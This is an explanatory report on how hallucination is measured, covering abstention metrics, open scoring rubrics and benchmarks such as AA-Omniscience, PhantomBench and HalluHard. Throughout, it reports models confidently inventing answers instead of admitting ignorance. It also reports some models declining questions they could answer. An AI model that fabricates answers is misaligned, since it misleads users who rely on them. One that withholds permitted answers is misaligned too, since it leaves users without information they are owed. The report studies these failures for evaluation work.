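With *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and *a* abstentions, the main metrics are:

- accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *i* + *a*)
- error rate = *i*/(*c* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *i* + *a*), which is the average score when *L* = 1
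- hallucination rate = *i*/(*i* + *a*), the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the last two for Artificial Analysis' knowledge test. It also has a category for partly correct answers, which count towards the denominators but not as right or wrong. OpenAI's hallucination rates, such as those for PersonQA, are often error rates in this sense.

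OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small models in 2025. The last row of the table adds an imaginary model that never answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | 99% |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 2 points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini's, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Its net score is 47 points lower. Even a penalty of *L* = 0.05 puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead, by 20.7 to 20.3.

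The silent model beats both on net score, which is a poor result for a metric meant to identify useful assistants. Jackson and colleagues point out the same problem in their own test, where a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point per error. With that penalty, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score 9, the silent model 0 and o4-mini −13.5. However, ranking the silent model higher is reasonable if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because a model that is wrong more often than right then does more harm than good on those questions.

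Wei and colleagues also considered the F-score, a kind of average of overall accuracy and accuracy on the questions attempted:

F-score = 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*i* + *a*)

They warned that the F-score rewards any guess with at least a 50% chance of being right, but it can reward less likely guesses too. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so the score rises whenever *p* is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right. Deducting a fixed penalty for each error avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the penalty.

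### Comparing models that abstain at different rates

Each of these metrics measures a model at only one level of caution, so we can't tell from the table above whether GPT-5-thinking-mini has more knowledge than o4-mini or just abstains more readily.

A risk-coverage curve plots the share of a model's answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of questions it answers (coverage). To draw it, a tester sorts the model's answers from most to least confident and works out the risk for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. The curve makes it easy to choose the best confidence cut-off when the penalty for wrong answers changes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes an equivalent curve of accuracy against the rejection rate.

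Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Risk | Score at *L* = 0 | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 most confident | 38 | 2 | 5% | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| 70 most confident | 56 | 14 | 20% | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 60 | 20 | −60 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row, but the best policy shifts from answering everything to answering 70 and then 40 as the penalty rises, so no single row gives the model's "true" score.

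OpenAI's figures give only one point on each model's curve. GPT-5-thinking-mini had 48% coverage and 54% risk, while o4-mini had 99% coverage and 76% risk. A fair comparison would need o4-mini's risk on the 48% of questions it was most confident about.

Calibration error instead measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The usual version, which OpenAI reported for GPT-4, is expected calibration error. To calculate it, group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then gives 40 at 50% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

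Wei and colleagues measured confidence on SimpleQA in two ways. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the more confident answers were right more often, but every model's stated confidence was too high. When they asked the same question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the measure of confidence, o1-preview was close to calibrated. A calibration score therefore depends on how the tester measures confidence.

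HLE, the expert exam, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and its developers suggest that a high calibration error points to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model can have either one without the other. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, although all its answers are false. If its answers were all correct and its confidence were still 0%, its calibration error would be 100%, although it would never hallucinate.

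### Stating the penalty in the question

When a test hides its penalty for errors, a model can't determine when to abstain, and developers can reasonably complain that the penalty doesn't suit their product. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are questions with the scoring rule attached. With a net score, for instance, a note would state that wrong answers lose a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With plain accuracy, the model would be instructed to give its best guess. They want developers to add such notes to the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because separate hallucination tests attract little attention.

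In February 2026, they tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions using four frontier models. They wanted to know whether a developer who looks only at the scores would adopt a consistency check, a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

Each cell below shows the score before and after adding the check, in points out of 100.

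| Model | Accuracy, rubric unstated | Net score, rubric unstated | Accuracy, rubric stated | Net score, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

A developer might reject the check because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points, as the first column shows. But it also lowered the error rate, which is accuracy minus net score, by about 30 points, from 44% to 14%. An accuracy leaderboard would show only the drop in accuracy.

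When the instructions stated the rubric, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at those two penalties. They would have done better by never answering, and the instructions gave them enough information to work that out.

The evidence for *stating* the penalty is weaker than the evidence for having one. In the second column, the check also raises the net score when the rubric is unstated, so developers would already have a reason to adopt it under a hidden penalty. The gains of 1 or 2 points in the third column come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalised, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which has little to do with recognising ignorance.

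The scores before the check are the best argument for open rubrics. Stating the penalty, with no other change, raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Inviting guesses raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, because it had been abstaining on about a third of the questions. When the rubric was unstated, accuracy partly measured each model's default choice between guessing and abstaining.

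In a rerun of the two small OpenAI models with no rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right, got 20.8% wrong and withheld the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the instructions asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions than before, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points. More than nine in ten of the extra answers were therefore wrong, so it had mostly been right to withhold them.

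### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Wang and colleagues report less encouraging results in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They tested models on HLE, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and told them of increasing penalties for wrong answers. The models kept answering almost everything, even when the penalty was high enough that the best policy was to abstain often. Their decisions mostly matched the best policy at penalties up to 5, where answering is more often worthwhile, but abruptly got worse from about 10.

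In *Honesty over Accuracy*, frontier models also almost never abstained, even though the prompts clearly explained the scoring and the goal. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 100. The prompt also told the model to maximise its expected reward, which means answering only when more than 99% sure.

Difficulty with the arithmetic may be part of the problem. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions under scoring rules that ranged from +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to +8 and −1. If refusing earns nothing, answering is worthwhile above about 89% confidence under the first rule and 11% under the second. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse under the second rule. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not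 Threshold Compliance* (2026), models did refuse more as the penalty grew, but not often enough to maximise their score, or not on the right questions. Their decisions improved when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

Wording matters too. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one study in which models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, although the two can be mathematically equivalent, and another in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues offered a reward for abstaining, which may help explain why their models adjusted and others didn't. But they got similar results with penalties in a small comparison, so the difference in questions probably also matters. SimpleQA questions are about isolated facts, while working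 through a mathematics problem can make a model more confident in the answer it reaches.

If models can't follow a stated penalty, an open rubric is still a useful test because it exposes the failure, but it won't reliably fix it. A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model by asking for a confidence estimate and withholding answers below the cut-off. Wang and colleagues found that this improved scores, though training models to respect penalties is a separate problem.

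### Most users never mention a penalty

Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong date, and Kalai and colleagues concede that unstated rubrics are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain correctly when a question includes a scoring rule and still guess in ordinary conversation.

The experiment above suggests how much a model's default behavior matters. With no rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 withheld about 33% of its answers, GPT-5 about 7%, Grok 4 about 4% and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. An open rubric would hide these differences, which users experience. A business that builds on a model could state a threshold in the system prompt, so the ability to follow one has some practical use. But a benchmark for ordinary chat also needs questions without a rubric and a penalty that reflects how much errors harm the people asking.

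### One penalty for very different mistakes

The harm from a wrong answer varies greatly. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a false statement about how many people a lift can carry. For the lift, an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank the outcomes from a right answer as best to a wrong one as worst, but don't specify how far apart they are.

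In some tasks, such as coding new features, an attempt that might not work can still be useful (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A programmer who can run a patch and discard it has no reason to want a 90% threshold, which weakens the case for adding heavy penalties to SWE-bench. Heavy penalties make more sense for patches that nobody will test properly.

The preprint replies that a stated threshold doesn't have to match real harms. It can be arbitrary or even random, since the test is whether the model adapts to it. That is a fair defence of open rubrics as a test of control. But a good score then doesn't show that a model can judge for itself which mistakes would be serious, and a doctor or engineer would need that judgement.

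### Hedged and partial answers

Sorting responses into right, wrong and withheld misses many of the ways people express doubt. SimpleQA's grading instructions accept a hedged answer if it is correct and reject it if it is wrong. If James is the wrong answer, "I'm certain it's James" and "it may be James, but please check" get the same score, even though the warning in the second could prevent harm.

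Useful partial information can also go unrewarded. If someone was born on 30 September, "sometime in autumn" is true and may be all the user needs, but SimpleQA's rules would count it as not attempted. Requests for clarification also count as not attempted, so an assistant that asked where the user had seen "PGGB" would score the same as one that declined to help.

Benchmarks differ on which answers count as wrong and which as withheld. SimpleQA marks a response incorrect if it offers several possible sets of names for Barack Obama's daughters, even if one set is right. In an example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of them correct, and the response counts as an abstention. The same habit of adding tentative suggestions could therefore give a model a high hallucination rate on SimpleQA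 and a low one on AA-Omniscience.

Scoring stated confidence would capture some of what these categories miss, but either models would have to give a number or graders would have to convert phrases like "I would guess" into one. The preprint calls its scheme a "false trichotomy" and defends it as better than a false choice between right and wrong.

### A low hallucination rate can mean ignorance

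Hallucination rate excludes right answers, so a model that can answer almost nothing correctly can still score well by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in a recent ranking by Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% but led the same company's ranking by net score in early 2026, with 13, according to VentureBeat. It got 54% of the questions right and answered most of the other 46% wrongly.

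The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on and nothing else changes, its hallucination rate rises to 30/40, or 75%.

Adding accuracy to the ranking, as Artificial Analysis does, offsets this. With its current weights, a guess would raise the original model's expected score only if the guess were more than about 59% likely to be right, even though accuracy counts for twice as much as avoiding hallucinations. But that threshold depends on the model's other answers, so two models with different scores have different incentives to guess on the same question. A fixed penalty for wrong answers would give them the same incentive. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers is simpler still, since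 anyone can then apply the penalty that suits their use.

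## How often do current models answer when they should not?

In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis reported that only 3 of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones on AA-Omniscience, their test of difficult facts. A year later, on a harder version of the test, the best model gave about 13 right answers for every wrong one. But some of the most knowledgeable models still guess on most of the questions they can't answer, and a model that abstains on one test may guess on another.

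### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. One question is which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the flawed ones. The first draft of one contract-law question left out the court and the year, so several cases could have been correct answers. GPT-5 discarded a question about the date of the last change to Python's documentation because the answer depended on one particular source. Jackson and colleagues wanted facts that only an expert in the field would know, and they tested the questions on models from many labs to make sure they were hard enough.

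The models answer closed-book. Their instructions are to give just the answer or, if they don't know it or need more context, to make that clear, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". These instructions discourage guessing, which users rarely think to do, but they aren't a full open rubric because they leave out the one-point penalty for a wrong answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For example, the right answer to a question about the heating value of coke made from coal is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is partly right, which scores zero like an abstention, and "28.0" is wrong. The grading instructions are stricter about version numbers, and "1.5" counts as wrong if the answer is "1.5.0", so some of the errors are imprecise rather than made up.

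Closed-book knowledge still matters for assistants with web search, because a model uses it to choose search terms. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a query about MCP that clearly refers to Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

### From 4.8 to 54

Claude 4.1 Opus led the first ranking with a net score of 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

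These scores aren't directly comparable, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Removing them lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the rise. Jackson and colleagues had published a tenth of the original questions, and a model that had learned those answers in training would do better on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

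The table below compares some models from each ranking. Artificial Analysis publishes the accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates, and the other figures are approximations calculated from those.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original test, November 2025** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
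| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | just above 0 | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| **Version 1.1, autumn 2026** | | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Compared with the previous year's leader, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 23 more questions in 100 right and 27 fewer wrong, so it has improved in knowledge and also guesses less when it lacks the answer. Fable 5.1 has improved mostly in knowledge. Its hallucination rate is higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's was, but its error rate is lower because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to guess at.

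In November 2025, Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates. In version 1.1, Google has the two lowest, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon, although its Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in the original test. A developer can evidently change this behaviour a lot within about a year.

### Why the most knowledgeable models aren't the most restrained

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy in the first ranking, but when they couldn't answer correctly, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half their accuracy, but it had the lowest hallucination rate and a higher net score than GPT-5. Different models also lead on accuracy and hallucination rate in version 1.1. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and a hallucination rate of 69%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three by net score, so its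 accuracy can't be above about 48%.

Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 is the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right and 17 more wrong than Carbon. If a right answer earns one point, Fable 5.1 scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. A penalty that small might be reasonable for someone brainstorming quiz questions, but Carbon would be the obvious choice for a pharmacist.

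A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict whether it will decline to answer when it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's general intelligence index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they often guessed. Among open models, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, scored higher on AA-Omniscience than some larger and generally more capable models because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

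Results also varied by field. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 did not have the best overall score, so a hospital choosing a model by overall score would have missed the one that did best in health on this measure.

### When the same model guesses on one test and abstains on another

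*Jais 3* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models and its partners, compares six open models for Arabic and English with commercial models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions based on SimpleQA. The report gives each model's F-score and how often it abstained on questions it didn't get right. These two figures determine the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Net score | Hallucination rate |
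|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 25% | 0% | 50 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 28% | under 1% | 45 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% | 27% | 47% | −2 | 37% |
| Jais 3 375B | 3% | 6% | 91% | −3 | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave about the same number of wrong answers, although Sonnet 5 looks much more reliable when judged by hallucination rate. Sonnet 5 abstained on almost half of the questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered many more correctly. When Sonnet 5 answered, it was wrong about half the time, compared with a little over a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol.

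The largest Jais model is a more extreme case. *Jais 3* emphasises that when the model couldn't give the right answer, it abstained 94% of the time. That figure is accurate, but about two-thirds of the answers the model did give were wrong. Its low hallucination rate on these questions comes more from a general reluctance to answer than from an ability to tell which of its answers are right. It did better on AA-Omniscience, where it answered 20.5% of the questions correctly and about 14% incorrectly.

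A model's abstention rate on one test is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash never abstained on SimpleQA Verified, but on AA-Omniscience it abstained on 54% of the questions it didn't get right. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model, the figure rose from 3% to 83%. AA-Omniscience's standard instructions discourage guessing, which probably explains much of the difference, though the questions differ too. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 1% to 6%.

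Sonnet 5 also guessed more in Arabic than in English, although it got slightly fewer questions right. In Arabic, it abstained on 41% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 63% in English.

The amount of thinking mattered most for the Jais models. At high effort, all six abstained on at least 80% of the SimpleQA Verified questions they didn't get right, but at low effort each abstained on less than 3%. Switching such a model to low effort therefore gives faster answers, but the model almost never abstains on this kind of question. The developers didn't isolate which part of the training makes the models abstain.

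### Questions with no good answer

More knowledge doesn't always help, because some questions have no good answer, such as the earlier ones about the 2050 Olympics and George Orwell. Both come from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues that covers many kinds of unanswerable question. Models of different sizes and families all had trouble abstaining, and training for reasoning made them worse at it.

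*Jais 3* includes newer results from HalluScore, an Arabic test by Alansari and Luqman. Of its 621 questions, 266 have a false premise or can't be answered, and the model should point this out. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86%, GPT-5.6 Sol 82%, Claude Sonnet 5 72% and the largest Jais model 71%.

The two models that guessed most on SimpleQA Verified therefore did best here. This fits the finding by Ren and colleagues that many models are better at spotting flawed questions than at recognizing what they don't know. But the score also covers the 355 ordinary questions, where knowing more helps. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed about 87 questions, so it could have failed on anywhere from none to a third of the flawed ones.

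*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) avoids this ambiguity by asking only about things that don't exist, using more than 60,000 invented names. Any information a model gives about one of these names must be made up, so the grader doesn't need an answer key.

To invent a term, the researchers combined parts of real words and put the result into a real phrase. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events, creative works and places, they joined the distinctive part of one name to the standard part of another, as in "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and dropped any name that appeared there.

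For each name, the researchers asked whether the thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the full set. On average, they failed on 16.2% of the names when asked whether the thing existed and on 33.4% when asked what it meant. Across all the questions, Gemma 3 12B made something up 73.3% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 7.3% of the time.

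The wording of a question can matter a lot. When Jung and Gonen tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller set, it failed on 2.8% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 35% when asked what they meant. It usually identified a term as suspect when asked directly, yet it still explained some of these terms when the question assumed they were real. With invented events, creative works and places, it failed about 29% of the time on both kinds of question, so asking first whether something exists isn't a dependable safeguard.

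Training a model for a particular field didn't reliably reduce made-up answers, even though doctors and lawyers would be more inclined to trust a specialist model. A medical version of one model made up answers for 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But another medical model did worse than the one it came from, at 76% compared with 67%, and a legal model failed on 90% of invented legal terms, up from 64%.

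Larger models weren't reliably better either. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models mostly did better up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did worse. When asked where invented events took place, it answered 43% of the time, compared with 16% for the 14-billion version.

Reasoning models failed more often than others on most types of question, as AbstentionBench would suggest. But letting a reasoning model think longer seemed to help. GPT-OSS 20B explained 55% of invented terms at low effort and 41% at medium effort. These figures exclude responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which were common at the higher settings, but the difference is in the same direction as in the Jais results. Reasoning training may encourage guessing, even if models that have had it are more careful when they think for longer.

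These rates may not apply to current assistants, because the models all date from 2025 or earlier and had no web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, because the search finds nothing. Some of the invented names, such as "levamisole dermatitis", are also less clearly fictional than others. Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model that describes one isn't inventing much, even though the exact phrase didn't appear in the collection.

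### False claims inside an "I don't know"

An abstention can still include false claims. A model might correctly write that it has never heard of a term, then describe a similar one and get the details wrong. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found specific factual claims about related things in 23 of them. Eleven of those, or 17% of the 64, contained something false or non-existent.

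The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. Even about 10% would be a problem for tests that count every abstention as harmless. Users may also be less likely to check these claims, because a model that has just said it doesn't know seems honest.

The obvious remedy, a bare "I don't know", often leaves out the most useful part of a reply, which is related information. Someone who misspells the name of a medicine, for example, needs the model to suggest the right one. The model can do this safely only if it applies the same caution to the suggestion as to the original question.

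### Declining questions they could answer

A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on PhantomBench, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common real things that each appeared at least 500 times in their text collection. Many of the models abstained far less on these than on invented names. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had some of the best results on invented names, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on real ones, so their good results came partly from abstaining more in general.

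Some of those abstentions were sensible responses to poor questions, not excessive caution. The models got the same set of questions about every name, so a model might have to say where a scientific concept "took place". In many abstentions on common things, the model accepted that the thing existed but didn't give it a date or a location.

Rare things, with no more than 15 appearances, are harder to judge. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.76 with those on rare real names, but only at 0.32 with those on common names. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names are a good substitute for rare ones when testing for hallucination. The result also suggests that these models have trouble telling rare names from invented ones. If they rely on familiarity, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to, they will decline some questions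 about obscure things they learned about.

A withheld answer usually doesn't show what the model would have said, so measuring this failure means asking again under different conditions. *Jais 3* includes such a comparison by accident. When the developers reduced the thinking effort, the models answered far more questions and their F-scores on SimpleQA Verified rose at every model size. An F-score can't rise when a model answers more questions unless it also gets more of them right, so at high effort the models must have withheld some answers that they got right at low effort. A few of those may have been lucky guesses, but guessing rarely produces the correct name or date.

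Claude Opus 4.5 likewise got more SimpleQA questions correct when Kalai and colleagues invited it to guess. We can't tell from either result how many of the extra correct answers the model could have identified in advance. If it couldn't distinguish them from the wrong answers, it may have been right to withhold both.

### Easy questions, most of the time

Models also give wrong answers to questions they can clearly answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from November, measured how consistently 18 models handle elementary tasks. One of the 544 prompts shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

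The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. On a single attempt, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Given four attempts, they got at least one right answer in every family. But when they had to be right on every version, every time, they passed only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families. The weakest of the 18 models had an 80-point gap between what it could do at least once and what it could do reliably.

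Small error rates add up quickly when someone relies on a model repeatedly. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each attempt has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row, if its errors are independent. A person who tries a task once and sees it work learns little about whether it will work every day.

Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. He interprets the top score to mean that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. But one in thirteen is the share of question families in which the model made at least one error, so its error rate on a single question is much lower.

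People who only type questions would see even fewer of these wrong answers, since visual perception accounted for 73% of them. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Most of these mistakes have little to do with missing facts. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture has all the information it needs, so teaching it to say when it doesn't know someone's birthday wouldn't help. It would need to detect that its perception or reasoning was unreliable.

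### How often would an ordinary user see an error?

These figures don't show how often current models answer when they should not, because none of the tests uses a representative sample of what people ask. Jackson and colleagues selected questions for difficulty, and version 1.1 removed more of the easy ones. Jung and Gonen used made-up names. Even the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are a biased sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a reader.

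The mix of questions can matter as much as the choice of model. Suppose 5% of someone's questions are as hard as those in AA-Omniscience v1.1, and the assistant gets 1% of the others wrong. Fable 5.1, which gets 22% of the hard questions wrong, would then get about 2% of all questions wrong. Carbon, which gets 5% of the hard ones wrong, would get 1.2% of all questions wrong. For a specialist whose questions are hard 30% of the time, the overall error rates would be about 7% for Fable 5.1 and 2% for Carbon.

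This example assumes that the models behave in conversation as they do in the test, which is doubtful. AA-Omniscience's instructions discourage guessing, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on SimpleQA Verified suggest that some models guess far more on other questions. Web search should reduce errors about facts that are easy to look up. Ordinary replies are also much longer than a name or a number, so one reply can contain both true and false claims.

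## How is truth checked in long answers and in answers that use the web?

SimpleQA can grade each response as a whole because each question asks for one fact. A biography may contain twenty facts. If only the birthplace is wrong, marking the whole biography "correct" hides the error, and marking it "incorrect" gives it the same grade as one that is entirely made up. A single grade also doesn't show how serious an error is, such as whether a medical explanation gets a drug's history or its dose wrong.

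Counting mistakes also misses answers that are true but uninformative. Martin Monperrus, a researcher, asked 29 models about his own life and counted the false statements by hand. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made none, and GPT-5.1 made two. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepted this as true, since he isn't famous, but pointed out that the model had failed in a different way by giving him no information.

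### Checking one claim at a time

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, helped establish the usual method for checking long answers. It breaks an answer into atomic facts, each small enough to be either right or wrong, and checks them individually.

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and died in 1935." That sentence makes four claims, about her birthplace, her year of birth, her prizes and her year of death. She died in 1934, so the evidence supports three of the four. The combined score is the factual precision:

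precision = supported claims / all claims checked

Here it is 75%. An opinion or a historian's interpretation doesn't fit this scheme, because no source can settle it.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) followed in 2024, along with a set of questions called LongFact. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE works. A language model first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, so "She shared the first with her husband" would become "Marie Curie shared her first Nobel Prize with Pierre Curie". For each claim, a model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

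SAFE works well for facts found in encyclopedias, but it uses only the short extracts on a search results page, not the full pages. It can therefore reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

Precision also favours short answers. A model that makes five safe claims will usually score higher than one that makes the same five and adds ten riskier ones, even if eight of the ten are right and useful. Testers can correct for this by also measuring recall, the share of the important facts that the answer includes, but then somebody has to decide which facts are important.

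### How small error rates add up

A low error rate per claim can still mean a high error rate per answer. If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If an answer makes 20 claims and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To get 95% of such answers completely right, a model could make only about one error in every 390 claims.

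Real errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the employer, the birthplace and the awards wrong together. In 100 answers of 20 claims each, a 1% error rate means 20 false claims. These would affect about 18 answers if they were spread at random, but only 5 if each affected answer contained four. The error rate per claim is the same in both cases, so a tester who wants to know how many answers are safe to use also has to count the answers with no false claims.

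### Following the citations

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult even for models that can search the web. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One legal question is whether a court can hear a witness who says the accused had planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the tested model has replied three times. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

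For the three subjects other than programming, a grader based on GPT-5-mini checks up to five randomly chosen claims from each reply. It searches up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence, and can open web pages and PDFs instead of relying on extracts. It then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

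Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the right paper. But according to that paper, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. The claim is therefore false, and someone who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the grader judges each one as a whole. It looks for software packages that don't exist and for invented functions, such as *read_jsonl* in pandas, a popular Python library. These are some of the hallucination rates:

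| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
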